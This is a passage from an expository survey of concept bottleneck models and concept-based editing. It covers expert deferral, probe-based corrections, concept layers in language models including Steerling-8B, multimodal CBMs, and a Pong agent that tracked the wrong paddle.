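Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about a bone spur and the radiologist has a 10% chance. With λ at 0.05, the radiologist should check the finding, because 0.10 + 0.05 is less than 0.30. If the model has only an 8% chance of being wrong about narrowing, she shouldn't check it even if λ is zero. A rule that always picks the model's least certain concept ignores her chance of error, so it may keep sending her findings she often gets wrong.

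A network can't easily learn from this cost directly, because counting errors gives no gradual signal for improvement. Pugnana and colleagues therefore use a smoother loss. Without a price for asking, the loss for one concept is

−log q(true value) − [expert is right] × log q(ask)

where q is the probability the model gives to each output, and the bracket is 1 if the expert is right and 0 otherwise. The lowest average loss makes q(ask) proportional to the expert's chance of being right, and each other output proportional to that value's chance of being true. If the expert is right 90% of the time and the concept has a 70% chance of being present, "ask" gets the highest score. Another version of the loss includes the price.

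Pugnana and colleagues prove that minimising these losses also minimises the corresponding original objective. The proof requires each predictor to be trained independently, with its own parameters. The method needs the expert's answers for the training examples, so a model trained on one radiologist's mistakes may refer the wrong questions to another.

In tests on CUB, the simulated expert always knew the species but sometimes gave wrong concept values, with errors based on how uncertain the original annotators had been. Letting the model ask about concepts then had no clear advantage over letting it ask only for the species. In one example, however, the model asked about five of a sparrow's 112 attributes, including its underparts, which were partly hidden by grass. Some of the expert's answers were wrong, but together they still corrected the model's prediction of the species.

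Asking a person for the final answer can also make up for missing concepts. On a version of CIFAR-10 with human answers, the listed concepts couldn't distinguish deer from cats. When asking carried no penalty, the model classified about 82% of the images itself, and the combined accuracy of model and people was 98.4%. With the penalty λ at 0.5, accuracy fell to 82.9%, about the same as for an ordinary CBM.

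Pugnana and colleagues set the same penalty for asking a person about a concept as for asking for the final answer, although they expect people to find concepts easier to judge. In *DeCoDe*, He, Zou and colleagues (2025) propose a wider choice, in which the AI answers alone, the human answers alone or the two work together.

The experts in Pugnana and colleagues' tests were simulated or had answered in advance, so the tests don't show how people respond when a model prompts them for an answer. Such prompts might get more people to edit concepts. In the email and sparrow studies, about a third of the people who could edit concepts never did so on their own initiative.

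## Concept corrections in language models, game-playing agents and existing networks

A radiologist can correct a CBM because it has a unit for each concept. Most networks have no such units, and rebuilding a large network as a CBM takes computing power and many concept labels. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a way to correct an existing network without rebuilding it.

### Correcting a network that has no concept layer

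The method splits the network at one of its inner layers. The part before the split turns the image into a list of activations h, and the part after it, f, computes the answer from h. A correction then takes three steps:

1. Using a set of images with concept labels, train a probe q that predicts the concepts from h.
2. For a new image, look for activations h′ that are close to h and at which the probe reports the person's values, c̃.
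3. Run f on h′ to get the new answer.

The second step is an optimisation problem. The method searches for the h′ that minimises

λ L_C(q(h′), c̃) + d(h, h′)

The first term is small when the probe's output matches the person's values. The second is the distance between the old and new activations, which keeps the edit small. A larger λ brings the probe's output closer to the person's values but allows a bigger change in the activations. The network's parameters stay the same.

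Suppose an invented knee network has two activations, and a perfect probe for bone spurs computes 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂. One x-ray gives activations of 0.2 and 0.1, so the probe reports 0.2. The radiologist sees a clear spur and enters 1. The nearest activations at which the probe reports 1 are 0.68 and 0.74. What happens next depends on f:

| How f computes the grade | Grade before | Grade after |
|---|---|---|
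| 2h₁ + h₂ | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 4h₁ − 3h₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the second network, the correction has no effect. The activations contain information about spurs, and the probe detects it, but the output of f does not depend on the direction the probe uses to measure spurs.

To measure how well corrections work, the paper defines a network's intervenability as

average of [ L_Y(f(h), y) − L_Y(f(h′), y) ]

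This is the average drop in the loss on the answer when someone supplies concept values. It is the harm measure of Verghese and colleagues with the sign reversed. The average depends on both the network and how the person chooses which concepts to correct.

Intervenability can also serve as a training objective. Fine-tuning minimises

(1 − β) L_Y(f(h), y) + β L_Y(f(h′), y)

In the main experiments β was 1, so f was trained only on edited activations. The earlier part of the network and the probe stayed fixed. Like the intervention loss, this trains f to use the values a person supplies.

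The probe and the fine-tuning need concept labels only for the validation set, which is much smaller than the training set. On artificial data, corrections to the fine-tuned network still had a clear effect when the researchers cut the validation set to 0.5% of its size. A CBM trained on equally little data did worse.

On artificial data with a complete concept list, corrections helped the original network, but much less than they helped a CBM. Fine-tuning closed most of that gap. When the list was incomplete, the original network was more accurate than the CBM because it could use information outside the list. Fine-tuning made corrections more effective and kept that advantage. On animal photographs, the fine-tuned networks performed better than CBMs when concepts were corrected.

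Correcting the original network didn't help on chest x-rays. The task was to detect whether an x-ray showed any abnormal finding, and the concepts were 13 other labels taken from radiologists' reports. The probe's average ROC-AUC on the concepts was 0.743, against 0.744 for a CBM, so a weak probe was not an obvious explanation, although the CBM did better on a measure that gives more weight to rare findings. The researchers suggest that the network may not have relied much on these concepts, as in the second row of the table above. After fine-tuning, corrections worked better than in the CBM. The ROC-AUC for the answer before any correction also rose, from 0.789 to 0.808.

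However, the x-ray task is favourable for corrections, because a simulated person who supplies every specific finding nearly reveals whether there is any finding.

### Concept layers for classifying text

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) adds a concept layer on top of a pretrained language model. For Yelp reviews of businesses, the layer has 248 units with names such as "overpriced". A linear f with few non-zero weights then predicts whether the review is positive or negative.

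Sun and colleagues used models instead of people to label the concepts. ChatGPT listed concepts for each class, and a smaller model scored how similar each text was to each concept. The researchers then corrected the scores by setting a concept's score to zero if ChatGPT had listed it for a class other than the text's own. This raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points on average across four datasets. On Yelp, accuracy rose from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above the 97.8% of an ordinary fine-tuned model.

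The rule makes the labels depend on the class, as VLG-CBM's image labels do, so an accurate correction can cause f to make a wrong prediction in the same way. For example, if "amazing flavors" is on the list for positive reviews, a negative review that praises the food still gets a zero for that concept.

Sun and colleagues switched off the "overpriced" unit and tested the model on the whole Yelp test set. The prediction changed from negative to positive for 2,726 reviews, and a separate language model classified 79% of these as containing complaints about price, so the unit seems to track roughly what its name suggests. But the model was 98% accurate before the edit, so most of those reviews were probably negative. Switching off the unit removed price as a factor in the predictions, which a user might want, but it didn't correct a mistake.

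### Concept layers for writing text

Writing text requires far more information than a short list of concepts can hold, so the text-generating version of the model has unnamed units alongside the named ones, like a hybrid CBM. Both kinds of unit sit between the pretrained language model, Llama 3 8B, and a final linear layer that scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The concepts are the classes of each dataset, such as sport and business for news articles, so the existing class labels serve as concept labels.

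The final layer could ignore the "sport" unit if the unnamed units also indicated that the text was about sport. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the unnamed units, while training those units to make the classifier's predictions as uncertain as possible. If training succeeds, a linear classifier can't predict the concept from them. This serves a similar purpose to the localisation condition for hybrid CBMs. The unnamed units may still contain information about the concept in a nonlinear form, but the final layer is linear, so linear information is the most important kind to remove.

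To test the edits, they set one concept's unit to 100 and the others to 0, then had the model generate 100 tokens without a prompt. A separate classifier judged whether the text belonged to the chosen class. The third column gives the success rate expected if the edits had no effect.

| Dataset | Success with this training | Success without it | Rate if edits had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2 classes) | 82% | 57% | 50% |
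| Yelp reviews (2 classes) | 95% | 69% | 50% |
| News (4 classes) | 85% | 52% | 25% |
| Encyclopedia entries (14 classes) | 76% | 21% | 7% |

Sun and colleagues describe the results without the extra training as close to random. That is fair for the film reviews, but on the last two datasets the edits still worked two to three times as often as chance. The difference between the two versions is still large, but concept accuracy doesn't reveal it, because the two versions scored within half a percentage point of each other on every dataset.

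The extra training had little effect on fluency except on the film reviews, where the text's perplexity roughly doubled from 59 to 116. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text.

These edits are instructions rather than corrections. A radiologist who marks a bone spur on an x-ray makes a claim that is true or false. A user who sets "sport" to 100 asks for a text about sport, so the only test is whether the model writes one. Sun and colleagues built a chatbot with two units that indicate whether the user's request is harmless or harmful, and two that control whether the reply is harmless or toxic. The first pair was right 99.96% of the time, and the replies followed the second pair's setting 91% of the time.

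*Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) adds such a concept layer to a language model for proteins. No pretrained model could recognise the relevant concepts well enough to label them automatically.

### When the concept detector approves but the text is wrong

Setting a unit to a value such as 100 requires choosing that value, just as correcting a logit does. This is harder when each concept has a list of numbers. In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) studied a model that represents each attribute of a review, such as sentiment or tense, with 32 numbers. During training, an encoder computes these numbers from a real review. To write a new review, someone has to find suitable numbers without a text to compute them from.

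One obvious method is to adjust the numbers until the model's own concept classifiers predict the desired attributes. This is the search in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* without the distance term. The classifiers did predict the right attributes, but across four language models the generated reviews had them only 41% to 47% of the time, close to the chance rate of about 42.5%. Much of the text was repetitive or off topic.

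The search had found numbers unlike any that the generator had received in training. Their distance from the training values was 3.3 to 3.7, compared with about 1 for numbers computed from a real review. When Bing and Shao added a penalty for moving away from typical values, accuracy rose to 57% with one language model and 53% with another. Predicting the average values for each combination of attributes raised accuracy by a further 7 to 29 percentage points.

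Getting the intended output from a concept detector is therefore weak evidence that an edit will work. The detector and the generator take the same numbers as input, but training makes their outputs consistent only for the kinds of values that real texts produce.

### Steerling-8B and its 33,000 concepts

In February 2026, the company Guide Labs announced the release of *Steerling-8B* (2026), a language model with a far longer concept list. The model has eight billion parameters and writes by filling in blocks of masked tokens instead of producing one token after another.

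According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the model has 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 unnamed ones. Each concept has a direction in the model's internal space. Just before the final layer, the model splits its internal state h into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each of the first two parts is a sum of concept directions, weighted by how active each concept is. Because the final layer is linear, the score for every token is exactly the sum of the contributions from individual concepts and the remainder.

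The three parts add up exactly to h however badly the concepts fit, because the remainder is whatever the concepts fail to account for. Training therefore randomly switches off the remainder some of the time to discourage the model from relying on it. In the finished model, the concepts account for about 88% of the total size of the contributions. That figure counts named and unnamed concepts together, so it doesn't show how much the named ones contribute. Removing the remainder altogether made a smaller test model clearly worse, which suggests that even 135,000 concepts did not capture everything needed to predict text.

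Language models also produced the labels. One model tagged 44 million passages, software grouped the tags into concepts, and a smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus. A label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which token. If k_t is the predicted probability of the concept at token t, training compares the label with

1 − Π_t (1 − k_t)

which is the probability that the concept occurs at least once, if the tokens are independent.

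Guide Labs asked people to check the concept names. Reviewers saw the words most typical of a concept's passages and rated possible names for it from 1 to 5. The machine-written names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72. This is good evidence that the names suit the labelled passages, at least for the 34 concepts in this part of the study. The ratings don't show whether the trained model's units match the names, so a language model compared each concept's name with the tokens the concept promotes most. The average score was 3.77 out of 5.

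Two measures discourage the unnamed concepts from repeating the named ones. The unnamed part learns to reproduce what is left of h after subtracting the true named concepts, and a penalty reduces the correlation between the two parts. As with concept whitening, a lack of correlation doesn't rule out more complicated dependence. The overlap rose sharply late in the main training run, and a revised penalty later reduced it by 19%.

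Training also replaces the predicted concepts with the labelled ones part of the time, much as independent training does. In tests on a smaller model, the match between concept names and the tokens they promoted scored about 3.7 out of 5 when this replacement continued in half of the cases, and about 2.6 when it faded to zero.

### How well Steerling-8B follows an edit

Guide Labs steer the model towards a concept by adding the concept's direction to the model's internal state at several layers. The model still computes the concept unit's value itself, unlike when the unit is overwritten. They tried 72 randomly chosen concepts, and a language model scored each text from 0 to 2 for how clearly the concept was present and how well the text read. The first three rows come from the model before its final stage of training.

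| Method | Concept present | Text quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Concept direction added | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Concept direction added, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Adding the direction produced more of the concept than a prompt did, but the text was worse. On the combined score, which penalises poor results on either the concept or the text quality, the prompt got 1.156 and the further-trained model 1.148. At the earlier stage, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers applied the edit. They attribute this to the lack of such edits in the model's training, so the final stage included short phases that trained the model to respond to them.

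Writing for the company in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) said that Steerling-8B lets users inject or suppress any concept it has learned. The measured average is more modest, at 1.25 on the judge's scale, where 1 means the concept is only weakly present and 2 means it is clearly present.

When Guide Labs suppressed a publishing concept by subtracting it, words such as "Penguin" became less likely, but unrelated words such as "breakpoints" unexpectedly became more likely. Their directions happened to point the opposite way from the concept's. The company now subtracts the concept only from the scores of words that the concept makes more likely.

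Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six older open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. Those models are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the comparison doesn't show how much a concept layer would reduce a leading model's accuracy. In smaller models, the reduction didn't grow with the amount of computing.

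### Models that combine images and text

Classifying a news article often requires both its text and its picture. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues built f-CBM, a CBM that predicts a single list of concepts from both (*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2026). A language model proposed 195 concepts, and pretrained models scored how well each concept fitted the text and the image.

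f-CBM adds a penalty on leakage to its training loss. For each concept i, the penalty is

[ (I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)) / H(y) ]²

The penalty is zero when the predicted concept carries exactly as much information about the answer as the labelled one. Because it limits only the amount of information, a unit that outputs the opposite of its concept also has a penalty of zero, and the ordinary concept loss is still needed to make the output match the concept. The label predictor f uses a separate curve for each concept instead of a single weight, so training puts less pressure on the encoder to hide information that a linear f couldn't otherwise use.

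The table shows results for sorting news into four categories. The CT-CBM method selects a smaller set of concepts and uses a side channel only during training.

| Model | Accuracy | Task leakage | Effect of simulated corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.5% | | |
| Independent CBM | 97.3% | 0.027 | Helped at first, then slightly harmful |
| Label-free CBM | 98.1% | 0.388 | Almost none |
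| CT-CBM | 98.3% | 0.377 | Harmful |
| f-CBM | 97.7% | 0.005 | Helped throughout |

The row for the independent CBM may be unreliable, because the paper prints the same four figures for it on a second dataset, possibly through a copying error. f-CBM also scored well below the ordinary network on a test with 15 bird species, at 79.3% against 91.3%.

The simulated corrections used the same machine-made similarity scores that had served as training labels, so they don't show how well a person could correct f-CBM. Moreau and colleagues conclude that low leakage made the corrections work, but the models also differ in how accurately they predict concepts and in the form of f.

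### A Pong agent that watched the wrong paddle

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) gave such agents a series of concept layers. The first lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as the position of a ball. The second computes relations between objects, such as the distance between the ball and the agent's paddle. The agent uses these values to choose its action, and the researchers convert its strategy into rules people can read.

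The rules showed that the agent playing Pong, a video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, was following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The computer-controlled opponent tracks the ball, so the height of its paddle nearly always indicates the height of the ball, and an agent can win without learning to watch the ball. Ordinary deep-learning agents had the same weakness and played much worse when the researchers hid the opponent.

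As with the water-bird model that relied on "beach", correcting a concept value wouldn't have solved this. Delfosse and colleagues therefore removed the opponent's paddle from the agent's concepts and retrained it. The new agent learned to follow the ball and could play with the opponent hidden.

The repair was simple partly because the concepts had clear meanings. A program computes the distance between two objects with a fixed formula, so training cannot change what "distance" means or add hidden information to it. The remaining risk is that the system misidentifies an object. Few concepts in medicine or language have such a formula.

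### How a person knows what an edit means

Researchers can also steer a language model without concept labels by using the features that a sparse autoencoder finds, as discover-then-name image models do. Guide Labs mention features that earlier work found for the Golden Gate Bridge and emotional states. A person can strengthen a feature by adding its direction to the activations.

Researchers name a labelled concept before training, then train a unit to match examples that someone has already judged. They can check on other labelled examples how often it does. Autoencoder features are named only after training, when a person or a language model looks at the texts that activate a feature most and guesses what they have in common.

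Steerling-8B contains both human-labelled and unnamed concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes unnamed concepts that the company identified after training, including one for British spelling. Suppose the texts that activate such a concept most are all British newspaper articles. The concept might track spellings such as "colour" or it might track British subjects, and those texts alone don't show which. A user who strengthens it to get British spelling could instead get text about a British subject, such as Parliament. Telling the two apart requires testing the concept on articles about American subjects with British spelling and articles about British subjects with American spelling.

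A labelled concept needs the same test, because its unit may also track something that usually accompanies the concept. But with a labelled concept, a person has said in advance what counts as a mistake, so others can measure how often the unit makes one.

Guide Labs also objects that autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features, and that the language model was never trained to use those features in its computation. It cites work in which autoencoders with random components did about as well as fully trained ones on some tests. The company is promoting an alternative, but retraining an autoencoder can indeed change which edits are available, while a labelled concept keeps its name and test examples.

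Neither kind of name shows what an edit will do. The chest x-ray network contained information about labelled findings, but correcting that information had no useful effect until the network was fine-tuned. Conversely, strengthening an autoencoder feature may reliably change a text even if nobody has described the feature correctly. To know what an edit means, a person has to check separately which property of the input the unit or feature tracks and how editing it changes the output.
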